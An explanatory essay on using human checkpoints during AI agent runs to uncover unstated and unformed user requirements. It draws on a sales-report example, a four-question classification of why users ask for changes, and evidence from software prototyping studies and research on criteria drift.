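# Human checkpoints in AI agent runs as a way to find out what users want

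## What a human checkpoint is and the argument for it

A human checkpoint is a point before the end of an AI agent's work when a person sees the plan or part of the output and can change what follows. People usually defend checkpoints as a way to catch the agent's mistakes. Checkpoints can also help show what the person wants, even when the agent makes no mistakes.

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for a "quarterly sales report". The agent builds a set of tables with correct totals for January to March, April to June and so on. But the company's financial year starts in February, so none of the tables match the periods she reports on. Looking at them, she also notices that the totals barely change from one quarter to the next and that a breakdown by region would be more useful. She hadn't thought of that when she wrote the request. If the agent had shown her one table before building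 the rest, she could have raised both points then.

The mix-up over quarters comes from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of when agents should ask for clarification. In their hypothetical version, the agent takes 30 actions on the wrong table, which a single question at step two could have prevented. The regional breakdown would have been harder to discover by asking. No question about quarters would have revealed it, and "do you want anything else?" might not have either, because the manager had no view about regions until she saw the totals.

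### Agents, runs and specifications

An agent is software in which a language model chooses an action, such as querying a database or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it treats the task as finished. A run is everything the agent does between receiving an instruction and handing over a result. Gulati and colleagues found that agents with complete instructions needed from 1 to 121 actions per run, counting each tool call or message as one action.

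The instruction is whatever the user writes. A specification describes the conditions the result has to meet. For the sales report, it would cover the periods, the currency, how to treat returned goods, the intended readers and probably a dozen other things. Few people would write all that out for a colleague. The agent fills the gaps with assumptions, most of which are harmless.

Gulati and colleagues sort the missing information into four kinds, taken from an earlier benchmark: the goal (what the deliverable is), constraints (such as leaving out orders under some threshold), the input (which of two databases to use), and the context (background knowledge, such as the month in which the company's fiscal year begins). They also sort gaps by whether they make the task fail, lead to valid but unintended output, or turn out not to matter. The calendar-quarter tables are valid but unintended.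 Nothing in the run looks like a failure, because there is no error message and the totals agree with the ledger.

### The forms a checkpoint takes

With plan approval, the agent writes down what it intends to do and waits for a yes. An attentive manager would spot the problem in a plan that said "add up sales for January to March" but not in one that said "add up sales by quarter." Unlike final review, in which the person inspects the finished result, plan approval happens before there is any result. Changing course at that stage takes almost no work, but the person also has very little to look at.

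In a draft review, the agent shows the manager part of the result, such as the first table of a report, before building the rest. The draft may look just like a page of the finished report, but the other tables don't exist yet, so her correction changes how the agent builds them. If she made the same correction at final review, the agent would have to rebuild them.

The agent can also ask a question, such as "Fiscal or calendar quarters?", which shows the user one piece of its plan and lets her settle it. But the agent picks the topic, so the user hears only about gaps it has detected, whereas at final review she can object to anything. Agents also differ in how readily they ask, so how much a user can rely on questions depends on the model. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking a simulated user questions, and ran each through 100 sessions of office tasks with some information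 removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some of the gaps were harmless, so not asking was not always a mistake, and newer models have since replaced all three.

An interruption is the only form of checkpoint that the user starts. She may be watching the run or remember something later, and she sends a message such as "I should have said, our year starts in February". Giving an agent new or corrected instructions during a run is called steering. The user doesn't need to steer if she approves the plan or likes the draft. After final review, she can no longer steer and can only accept the work, ask for a revision or have the agent do it again.

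Many agents also ask permission before a risky step, such as deleting a file. These requests are checkpoints only in a limited sense. The person sees one action and can refuse it, but a manager asked to approve a query to the sales database can't tell from the request which quarters the report will use.

Whether a review is a checkpoint or a final review depends on where the run ends. If the manager had asked for only one table, to see how it looked, she would have been doing the final review of a very short run. Splitting a job into short runs therefore provides much of the same benefit as checkpoints. The distinction starts to matter when one instruction starts a long stretch of work.

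### Elicitation and testing

Software engineers have long used the term "requirements elicitation" for finding out what people need from a system. A requirement is a condition that the finished work must meet to be acceptable, and engineers discover these conditions from users, customers and anyone else with a stake. They do this through interviews, questionnaires, workshops, watching people at work, and prototypes, which are rough working versions that a customer can try. Some avoid the phrase "requirements gathering" because it suggests that the requirements already exist in complete form and only need to be collected. An engineer who simply asks customers what the system should do can never be sure of having heard everything.

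A tester checks whether the product meets a requirement that already exists. If a tester compared every total in the sales report with the ledger, every comparison would pass. But testing cannot reveal a requirement that nobody has expressed, which is why elicitation is treated as a separate activity.

One look at a draft can serve both purposes. The manager might spot a wrong sum and think of regions within the same minute. As agents get better at execution, reviewers will find fewer wrong sums, but it is much less obvious that they will have fewer second thoughts about regions.

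Engineers have also disagreed about when to elicit requirements. In the waterfall model, they complete the requirements before starting the design. In iterative methods such as agile development, they work out the requirements alongside the design and the code. An agent that takes one instruction and works to the end without further contact follows something like the waterfall model, with a very short requirements phase.

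### The argument in four premises

The case for checkpoints as a form of elicitation runs as follows.

1. Part of what a user wants is unstated or unformed when the run begins.
2. Seeing partial output brings some of it out, often better than questions do.
3. The work done before that point is partly lost.
4. The expected loss exceeds the cost of the review.

If all four hold, checkpoints keep some value even when the agent executes every step correctly.

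An unstated requirement is something the user already wanted and could have said if asked. An unformed requirement is something she could not have said at the start and recognises only on seeing an example. The fiscal quarters are unstated, unless the company's own files made them plain, in which case the agent misread its instruction. The regional breakdown is unformed. It is hard to deny that such requirements exist, but the argument depends on their turning up fairly often in real work with agents, which is an empirical question.

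Premise 2 contains two claims. It is easy to believe that people respond to drafts with new requests. The claim that drafts do better than questions is bolder, and whether it holds probably depends on the requirement. One short question settles the matter of fiscal quarters faster than any table could, but a draft works better when the user has no answer ready. A draft may also create the wish it appears to reveal. For example, a manager looking at tables by product might have asked for more detail on products and never thought of regions.

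The word "partly" matters in premise 3 because only the work that the agent cannot reuse is wasted. When the manager corrects the quarters, the agent can keep its connection to the database, its query and the layout of its tables, but it has to throw away the totals and any commentary on them. Almost nothing is wasted if the agent only has to change a few dates and run the query again, but most of the run may be lost if it has already built a sales forecast and staff targets on the wrong quarters.

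Premise 4 is the one most open to objection. Let *p* be the chance that a review reveals a misread goal, meaning that the agent is working towards something other than what the user wants. Let *L* be the extra loss if the user finds this out only at the end, and *c* the loss the review itself causes. The review is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*. *L* is smaller than the total wasted work, because some of that work has already been done by the time of the checkpoint. *c* includes the time the user spends reading, any time the agent sits idle while it waits, and the risk that a user who reacts to a rough fragment may ask for the wrong thing. In a two-minute run, *L* is so small that hardly any review could be worthwhile, so the argument's conclusion can be true of some runs and false of others.

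The condition about correct execution is an idealisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents working on their own had a 46% success rate in October on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the March figure, but it still leaves many failures for a reviewer to catch. The argument sets those failures aside to isolate what a checkpoint would be worth without them.

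One reply is that a better agent would improve at understanding as well as at execution. It would open last year's reports and see that the year starts in February. It might add the regional breakdown unprompted, because sales managers tend to want one. This reply is strong for unstated requirements, because the evidence for them is often in a file. Unformed requirements are harder to infer, because the agent would have to predict what a particular person will think of something she has not yet seen. It will sometimes guess right, but the argument for checkpoints still holds if it guesses wrong often enough to matter.

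### Finish first, then revise

The alternative to checkpoints is to let the agent finish and then revise. Its supporters can accept that users discover requirements by looking at output, since a finished report is also output and shows more than a fragment does. The manager can weigh the parts against each other and send back one set of corrections, without being interrupted along the way. If the agent can rebuild the report while she is at lunch, interrupting her three times to avoid a rebuild is not worthwhile. Agents' speed supports this view. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit METR, reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks that they complete.

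So the dispute is mostly about premise 4, and for short, cheap runs the rival policy looks right. The case for it is weaker when a second run is expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Those are unusually heavy users, and list prices overstate what the company itself pays, but at that scale a wasted run costs real money. The policy also assumes that the user can undo what the agent did, which isn't possible if the agent has already emailed the calendar-quarter report to the board.

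More is at stake in longer runs, and agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago. METR measures this with a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the upper limit of the test suite at roughly 16 hours, and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that point. The time horizon measures hours of human work, not how long an agent runs or how long a user could safely leave it alone.

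The tasks behind those figures were also self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program could check. They measure how well an agent carries out a goal that somebody has already defined. METR's November 2026 update adds far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Lee points out that in ordinary workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals may change as people work on a project.

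## Why a user asks for something different at a review

When the sales manager looks at a draft and asks for something different, she may have spotted a mistake or learned something about what she wants, and her message can read the same either way. Her request has five possible causes, and better agents may remove only some of them.

### Five reasons for a new request

An execution error is a failure to do what the instruction plainly says. For example, the manager asks for sales from February to April, but the agent's query stops at 23 April and misses the last week.

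A misreading is a wrong interpretation that the instruction and its context could have ruled out. This time she asks only for a "quarterly sales report", but last year's report is in the same folder and counts quarters from February. The agent uses calendar quarters anyway.

Without last year's report, no file would show that the financial year starts in February, so the start date would be an unstated requirement. The manager could have given the date if asked, but she didn't think to mention it.

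The regional breakdown is an unformed requirement, because she could recognise the need for it only after seeing the totals.

A changed requirement is a want that replaces an earlier one because of a new fact, a new idea or the draft itself. For example, the manager wanted dollars when she asked for them, but during the run head office told every department to report in euros. The draft might also change her mind if she had planned on a single page but likes the agent's product tables enough to drop that plan and ask for more of them.

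Only execution errors and misreadings are the agent's fault. The distinction between unstated and unformed requirements builds on work in requirements engineering. *Unknown knowns tacit knowledge in requirements engineering* lists several reasons a customer's knowledge may not reach the analyst. Customers may withhold it for their own advantage, leave it out by accident, fail to put it into words, or not realise that they have it. The first two cases produce unstated requirements, while customers in the last two may need an example. Neither side yet knows about some other requirements, which *Requirements elicitation towards the unknown unknowns* calls the most difficult problem in elicitation.

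### A test in four questions

To classify a request, ask these questions in order and stop at the first that settles it.

1. Would flawless execution of the words have avoided the request? If so, it corrects an execution error.
2. Would a careful reader with the same context have avoided it? If so, the agent misread the instruction.
3. Could the user have given this answer at the start, in reply to the right question? If so, the requirement was unstated.
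4. Does the user recognise the new requirement as fitting what she was after all along, or has it replaced an earlier want? If it fits, it was unformed. If it replaced something, it is a changed requirement.

The order of the questions matters because a manager who typed "February to April" could also have answered a question about dates. Someone who started with question 3 would wrongly classify her complaint about the missing week as an unstated requirement.

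In question 2, "the same context" means everything the agent could reasonably have consulted, including files it never opened. An agent that ignored the folder with last year's report has still misread its instruction. But the careful reader doesn't have the unwritten knowledge of a colleague who has spent five years at the company. How much searching is reasonable is a judgment call, which is easy when the agent missed a report in its working folder and harder when it missed one email among 40,000.

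In question 3, "this answer" means the answer the user gives now. If the manager had been asked about currency at the start, she would have said dollars, not the euros she wants now, so her case moves on to question 4.

A requirement counts as unstated only if the manager could have come up with it herself, so the "right question" can't be one that suggests the answer. "When does your financial year start?" qualifies because she has to supply the answer. If she says yes to "Would you like a breakdown by region?", she may be recognising a good idea when she hears it, which is close to what happens when she sees a draft.

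Question 4 is about how the new requirement fits her purpose. The answer does not settle whether she wanted it in some form before she saw the draft.

### Four hard cases

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes a developer who wanted pagination with explicit page navigation. The agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down. Following the word "pagination" exactly might not have helped, since a programmer could defend either reading. Whether the agent misread the request or the developer left a requirement unstated depends on what else is in the project. If every other list on the site has numbered pages, the agent misread the request, because a careful reader would have copied them. In an empty project there is nothing to copy, so the requirement was unstated, and the developer could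 easily have said how people should move through the list. Tang and colleagues put both kinds under "misread developer intent", and in 44% of the episodes with that label the developer had left a consequential gap in the prompt.

The toothpaste case comes from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using a web agent. Participants said they often left out preferences, such as a toothpaste brand, until they saw the agent acting against them. For most shoppers the brand is an unstated requirement, because they could easily have named it if asked. It becomes a misreading if the agent could see that the shopper had bought the same brand in her last six orders. A shopper who buys whatever is cheapest, but rejects a black charcoal toothpaste, had no brand to name and has discovered a limit she didn't know she had. Guo and colleagues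 classify the missing brand as "preference misalignment", along with cases where the agent ignored a price limit the user had typed, which are execution errors by the test above.

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets one in a neutral, formal tone. It feels wrong to him, but he can't say why. When the assistant asks what tone he wants, he doesn't know. He finds an emotional version too much and a toned-down version too distant. He realises only after several more turns that he wants something emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. He hasn't dropped any earlier preference, so his requirement was unformed rather than changed.

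That verdict assumes someone asked the writer a good question about style, which agents rarely do. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) tested how many of a user's hidden requirements different agents could uncover in conversation. Agents that conversed freely uncovered under 1% of the style requirements, while an agent with a structured interview plan uncovered 55%. A user who never mentions tone may therefore have a clear view that nobody asked about. "What tone do you want?" is also a poor question. The writer might have been able to answer "How much of yourself do you want the reader to see?", in which case he already knew part of what he wanted but hadn't said it.

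In the last case, the agent's own work turns up a fact that leads the user to ask for something different. Suppose the agent reports that one customer's bulk order accounts for nearly all the growth in the second quarter, and the manager asks it to leave that customer out. At the start she would have said to include everyone, so her requirement has changed. But perhaps she has always removed one-off orders from her reports and would have said so if asked about unusual sales. Then she already had the rule but hadn't stated it, and the new fact made it apply. People have many conditional rules like this, most of which never come up.

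A user who learns something new may change only part of a request. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) simulates users whose wishes change after the agent brings them information. These users mostly keep the core of their request and add features, such as more conditions for a chair they still need. This pattern is a plausible assumption built into the simulation.

Benchmark designers have started to separate some of these reasons. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes coding tasks while an agent is working on them. Its changes include newly disclosed constraints, corrective feedback and authorised revisions of the goal. These roughly match unstated requirements, corrections of the agent's mistakes and changed requirements, respectively. Unformed requirements have no obvious counterpart. They would be awkward to script because the designer has to write down in advance what the user will want.

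### What more reliable agents remove

In some respects, agents already execute their instructions almost perfectly. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had coding agents build browser games in runs that lasted hours and made around a thousand calls to the model. On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol was still working towards the approved goal 100% of the time in the last quarter of the run. It kept to its original plan less closely, at 91.4%, but nearly all the departures served the goal, typically because someone had approved more work after the agent wrote the plan. Losing sight of the task did not explain why some games were better than others. An agent that always follows its instructions will still build the wrong thing if they leave out what the user wants.

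Progress in real use is less even. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share involving faulty code shrank, while the share involving violations of explicit constraints grew. Those violations are mostly execution errors too, and the two trends suggest that agents are improving at different speeds at writing correct code and following explicit instructions. The share involving misread intent showed no significant trend in either code editors or command-line tools.

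Better inference should remove many misreadings, because the agent can find the evidence it needs. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses 205 simulated scenarios with requirements that an agent could discover by looking around. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and a reasonable person would expect it to spare active projects and files without backups. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. That figure overstates the problem in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. At least one also had to pass, so every scenario was possible for models of the time.

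Simple inference can identify much of what a user leaves unsaid. *AURA* (2026) tested questions whose literal wording hid the user's actual need, such as "where is X?" from someone who wants to know whether X is free. On a scale from 0 to 1 for meeting the hidden need, literal answers scored 0.22 and an ordinary agent scored 0.73. Adding an explicit step for inferring intent raised the agent's score only to 0.80. The test had just 100 questions, and a small model scored the answers.

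An agent can also meet some unstated requirements by guessing, because many people want the same things. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models met requirements that human reviewers considered important when the prompt left them out. In 41.1% of cases the models did so almost every time. They did best on formatting (70.7%), where one good default suits most users, and worst on requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. The guesses could also change when a model was updated. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. These are old models, and current ones probably guess better, but better defaults still can't supply facts specific to one company, such as when its financial year begins.

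### Can an agent predict what the user will recognise?

A better agent could predict requirements that the user hasn't formed yet. If it put a regional breakdown in the first draft, the manager would approve the draft without asking for a change. So the claim that unformed requirements will persist as agents improve depends on how well agents can predict them.

The most ambitious proposals give the agent a lot of data about the user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant that takes continuous screenshots of a person's computer and infers what she knows, believes and prefers. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, to predict what they would do next. A second model judged that 17.1% of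 the predicted sequences matched the person's behaviour well, or 26% when the predictor was confident. That is impressive given the thousands of possible actions, but it is far too low for an agent to build a report without checking with the user. A person's next action on a phone is also weak evidence of what she will think of a sales table.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) comes closer to the question. It gave agents the history of a user's past bookings and other requests, then left a choice open in a new request. In some cases the user had made the same choice repeatedly before. In others the agent had to apply a preference to a new kind of choice, for instance by picking an economy flight for someone who had booked cheap restaurants and compact cars. With the full history and no other clues, GPT-5 scored 52.7% on repeated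 choices and 21.2% on new ones. A method that keeps a running hypothesis about the user and checks it against past behaviour raised those scores to 82.3% and 39.9%. When the agent could also see the opening turns of the current conversation, where the user said a few words about the present task, the score on new choices rose further, to 68.0%.

Other tests of inferring preferences from history also gave modest results. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hid preferences in long conversations with simulated users. Leading models inferred them 37–48% of the time, and a much smaller model with special training did so 53–55% of the time. Models did worse when a preference contradicted the stereotype for that kind of person or had changed over time, which are the cases where a guess based on the average person fails.

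The preferences in these tests already existed, at least on paper. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested reactions to material that was new to the person, which is closer to a requirement the person hasn't formed yet. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin's responses with the person's across 19 new studies. The correlation between twin and human averaged about 0.20. On a measure of accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, models given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. In two earlier studies, twins had reached 85% and 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, but Peng and colleagues suspect that the questions there may have overlapped with the models' training data. Their own studies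 measured attitudes and choices in surveys, so they are indirect evidence about reports and essays.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether models that score answers could pick the one that suited a particular user. Without information about the user, the best model reached 70–75% accuracy, because personal tastes overlap with what most people like. Given the user's actual criteria, a model reached 98–99%, so the difficulty lay almost entirely in knowing the criteria. A few past choices reveal only some of those criteria. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy rose from 60% with one past choice to 73% with three, then levelled off. Users who haven't yet formed a requirement can't supply the missing criterion either.

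The best result for the objection comes from a very narrow domain. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that learned which vibration patterns people liked and predicted their choices between new pairs with 92.3% accuracy. Its users had first felt and compared examples over 40 rounds, which amounts to a long series of draft reviews. The system's accuracy therefore depended on the kind of process it would have to replace.

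The objection is strong for repeated work, though. Once the manager has asked for regions, an agent that can read the record of that request but leaves regions out next quarter has misread its instruction. A requirement the manager hadn't formed beforehand only has to come up once, provided the agent remembers it and the manager still wants it.

An agent that remembers past conversations can draw wrong conclusions about the user, and acting on them gives her a new reason to object. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), models drew conclusions about people from real conversations. The most common problem was overgeneralising, such as deciding that a user "is learning French" after one request for a translation. Hired annotators found the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, though the users themselves might have disagreed.

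On long jobs, the agent also has to make more guesses about what the user wants. If it makes ten independent choices and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 35% chance of getting them all right. Many of the wrong guesses won't matter, but a user with no settled view can't say in advance which ones will.

On current evidence, unformed requirements remain even when an agent executes perfectly, especially on work that is new to the user. That evidence reflects present methods of prediction, and newer models will probably predict more of these requirements. Changed requirements are harder to predict. The agent could not have learned about head office's switch to euros from any amount of history. A more capable agent may even cause more changes of mind, because it will find more facts that give the user reason to reconsider.

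### Why a chat log often can't settle the matter

If a log shows that a manager wrote "Please use our financial year" at a review, she could have had any of five reasons. She might have given the dates in an attachment that the log doesn't include, and the agent ignored them. Last year's report might have been in the folder, where the agent could have checked it. She might have known the dates and forgotten to mention them. She might have had no view about quarters until she tried to compare the tables with her budget. Or she might have wanted calendar quarters until the finance director rang.

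The test requires information that logs usually lack. Answering Question 2 requires the files and earlier conversations that the agent could have used. Questions 3 and 4 are about what the user would have said at an earlier time, and there is no record of this because the user wasn't asked then.

Tang and colleagues ran into these limits even with simpler categories. Two researchers labelling the same 100 episodes agreed on whether the problem had been resolved 92% of the time, but on its cause only 65% of the time. Across the full set, the cause couldn't be determined in 26.85% of episodes. They left users' preferences and desires out of the analysis because they judged that chat logs can't reliably show them. They also couldn't see when a developer fixed the code by hand without mentioning it. A count based on complaints will therefore miss some requirements, probably the small ones that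 are quicker to fix than to explain.

Asking users directly fills part of the gap. Guo and colleagues collected participants' explanations after the tasks and learned from them that the toothpaste preference had gone unmentioned. But such explanations can be mistaken, since a shopper who has just watched an agent choose the wrong toothpaste may easily believe that she had a brand in mind from the start.

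## Evidence that people find requirements by looking at drafts

Customers who can't describe the screen they want can often tell at a glance whether a screen is right. The software engineer Barry Boehm called this the IKIWISI problem, short for "I'll know it when I see it". It combines the first two premises of the argument for checkpoints, that instructions leave out part of what people want and that seeing a draft reveals it.

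A clean test would record what people say they want, show a draft to some of them, question the others, and count the new requirements from each group. The best-known studies do only part of this. Some compare finished products without counting requirements, and others record requirements as they emerge but have no comparison group.

### The 1984 prototyping experiment

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared two ways of building the same product. Seven student teams at UCLA spent ten weeks writing an interactive program for COCOMO, Boehm's model for estimating the cost of a software project. Four teams had to specify the program first, presenting a requirements document in week 3 and a design document in week 6. The other three wrote neither document but had to demonstrate a working prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave every team feedback on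 what it presented.

At the end, the researchers tried out all seven programs and scored them from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages per team:

| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Lines per hour | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
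| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |
| Sum of the four scores | 18.17 | 18.23 |

The prototyping teams got the same total score with about 40% less code and 45% less work. Both groups wrote code at nearly the same speed, so the prototypers saved time mainly by writing less of it. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of such studies, reports remarks from the students that suggest why the prototypers wrote less. When someone proposed a new feature, a specifying team would happily agree because it was "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise to add it if there was time.

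The scores fit premise 2 fairly well. It is much easier to tell whether a menu will annoy people when it is on a screen than when it is described in a document, and the prototypers did better on the two qualities that depend most on this kind of judgment. They did worse on functionality and on robustness, which covers crashes and lost data. A quick look at a prototype doesn't reveal much about either, just as the sales manager could judge the layout of one table without learning whether the agent's query can handle a missing month.

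But the experiment didn't count requirements. COCOMO's formulas and tables came from a textbook, so the main thing left to decide was the user interface, which took up about 70% of the code. The published comparison doesn't show how many interface decisions changed because of what people saw in week 5. The feedback also came from course leaders, not customers who needed the program for their own work.

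Other differences between the teams could explain part of the result. The prototypers had more programming experience, an average of 53 months against 36, and more than twice as much experience with Pascal, the language they used. Their teams were also smaller. The eleven students on the specifying teams spent about 212 hours each and the seven on the prototyping teams about 139, so the saving per person was about 34% rather than 45%. Some of that saving came from not having to write two documents. The people who scored the programs had also run the course and probably knew which method each team had used. With only three or four teams on each side, one unusually good team could change an average a lot.

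Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggested that specifying and prototyping both work because a team writing the final program is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time. If they are right, a prototype helps more by making the team think than by what it shows, and a careful plan might help as much. That would weaken the case for checkpoints in agent runs, because a user who glances at an agent's draft hasn't done the first round of thinking herself.

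In Aalborg in 1990, Mathiassen and Stage supervised two more student teams, who built the same product using both specifications and prototypes. Their programs had total scores of 27 and 29, far above the earlier groups' 18. However, these students had better tools, took fewer other courses and helped design the experiment, and their supervisors were two of the three raters. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore put little weight on the totals. They emphasize that the scores were even, with no weak area like robustness in the prototypers' programs, but call the findings inconclusive because there were so few teams.

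### Evidence from working software projects

Two later studies in Kwan and Berry's survey looked at commercial products. In the first, MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti collected data on 29 products from 17 internet software companies in the 1990s, and a panel of 14 industry observers rated each product against similar ones. Products that got market feedback earlier tended to score higher. Early feedback, effort spent on the architecture and the developers' experience together accounted for 54% of the variation in quality. The second study covered 29 projects from 2000 and 2001, and those that prototyped early tended to have higher productivity and fewer defects reported by customers.

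Unlike the UCLA teams, these companies had real customers. But they chose when to show a prototype, so good management may explain both the early prototypes and the good software. Both studies also relied on questionnaires. Together, the studies make it more plausible that early drafts help, but they don't show that the help comes from finding new requirements.

Kwan and Berry also describe a project that spent most of its time on requirements, but worked them out through drafts of a user's manual. Lihua Ou, a student, planned to spend two months on the requirements for a drawing program and four on programming it. Berry, her customer, made her keep working on the requirements for nearly five months. She wrote eleven versions of the manual, and some revisions were extensive because the two had badly misunderstood each other. The programming then took only 1.7 months, and the project finished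 on time.

Berry had used prototypes from earlier students, so he knew unusually well what he wanted, yet it still took eleven versions of the user's manual to write it down. The case is weaker evidence against drafts than it seems, because a user's manual describes what using the program will be like, and each version gave Berry something specific to object to. However, the case involved only one customer and one developer, and it doesn't show how many versions a customer without Berry's experience would have needed.

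Mistakes in requirements can also survive very careful specification. Engineers on SHOLIS, a British defence system for helicopter operations on ships, wrote the specification in a mathematical language and proved that it was consistent, but such a proof can't show that the customer would be happy with the result. The proofs found 16% of all the faults in the project, and tests of the complete system found another 21.5%. Most of the faults found in those tests came from mistakes in the requirements, not from code that failed to follow them.

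The timing of changes also suggests this. An Australian software centre recorded 77 changes on a project after overhauling how it worked out requirements. Only 2 came during the requirements phase, while 37 came during design and 31 during coding. This is roughly what one would expect if people notice what is missing once the work takes shape. However, neither project's figures separate things a customer had wanted all along from errors in a document or changes in circumstances, so they support premise 1 only loosely.

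### Designers and writers

Research on design offers a reason why some requirements don't exist at the start. In a 2001 paper on creativity in design, Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross described problem and solution as developing together, or "co-evolving". A designer tries a solution, the attempt changes her view of the problem, and the new view suggests another solution. On this account, the sales manager couldn't have asked for a regional breakdown at the start, because it addresses a problem she noticed only when she saw the totals.

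Linda Flower and John Hayes similarly proposed in 1981 that writers build a network of goals as they write, from general to specific, instead of starting with a complete set. Psychologists who think people construct preferences on the spot would go further and doubt that the finished goal existed beforehand in any form, but on either view the person needs something to react to.

This work mostly concerns people who make their own drafts. A designer learns from looking at a sketch and from the dozens of small decisions she makes while drawing it. Someone who hands the job to an agent learns only from looking at the result. The theory also concerns open-ended problems. A manager who asks an agent to convert 200 files to another format will probably not see her problem differently after the first ten. Co-evolution describes how requirements emerge during design, but it doesn't rule out that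 good questions would have brought them out too.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) made the closest observation of people changing their requirements while looking at AI output, and coined the term "criteria drift" for it in *Who Validates the Validators?* They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's output automatically. The developer chooses criteria, such as "no hashtags", and marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. Meanwhile, EvalGen generates several possible tests for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the developer's marks.

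Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the task the researchers gave them, GPT-3.5 Turbo read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet, and wrote a sentence about each entity. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Several went back to change earlier grades. The two people who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found this useful, and one said it had helped them find rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who hadn't started that way, thought the tool should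 make everyone look at 20 examples first. A third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," in almost the same words as Boehm's customers.

A written requirement can look complete without fully specifying what its owner wants. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but it didn't clearly cover cases like a tweet containing "#Nike", where the model might list the company without the symbol. One participant wanted Nike left out altogether, while another wanted it kept without the "#". EvalGen gave both of them the same test, which checked for the "#" character and so suited only the second participant. The first participant refined the criterion only after grading several outputs.

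Two other participants began by failing any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, and later decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. This change is harder to interpret. They may have realised that the strict rule was never important to them, in which case grading helped them find out what they wanted. Or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage, in which case the requirement itself changed. One of the two also said twice that they had given a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, not because the output was bad, so not every grade reveals what the grader wants.

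Shankar and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to determine all the criteria before a person has judged some outputs, but they can't establish that from nine people in one session each. Only three of the nine changed the prompt, so most were learning somebody else's task while working out their own standards. People working on their own material might have had firmer views from the start. Shankar and colleagues doubted that the drift would stop after an hour or two, because the participants had been fitting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, but they didn't run longer sessions. They also cite research on teachers, who often revise their grading rubrics as they see more students' work. That comparison helps their case, since teachers usually know the assignment well.

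EvalGen's users also saw many outputs of the same kind, and much of the drift came from differences between them, such as some outputs keeping hashtags that others dropped. A user who is shown one draft of one report has nothing to compare it with. The finding applies most easily to runs that produce many similar items, such as product descriptions or database records, where the agent could show the first 20 before making the other 2,000.

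Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different task in *MetricMate* (2025). They gave six people 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital chatbot and asked them to list criteria for how the chatbot should behave. The participants started from what they expected of such a system and revised their lists when real exchanges didn't fit. They also disagreed about remarks like "I am sorry you are not feeling well". One participant wanted the chatbot to skip them and two others valued them as a sign of empathy, so no single default would have pleased all three.

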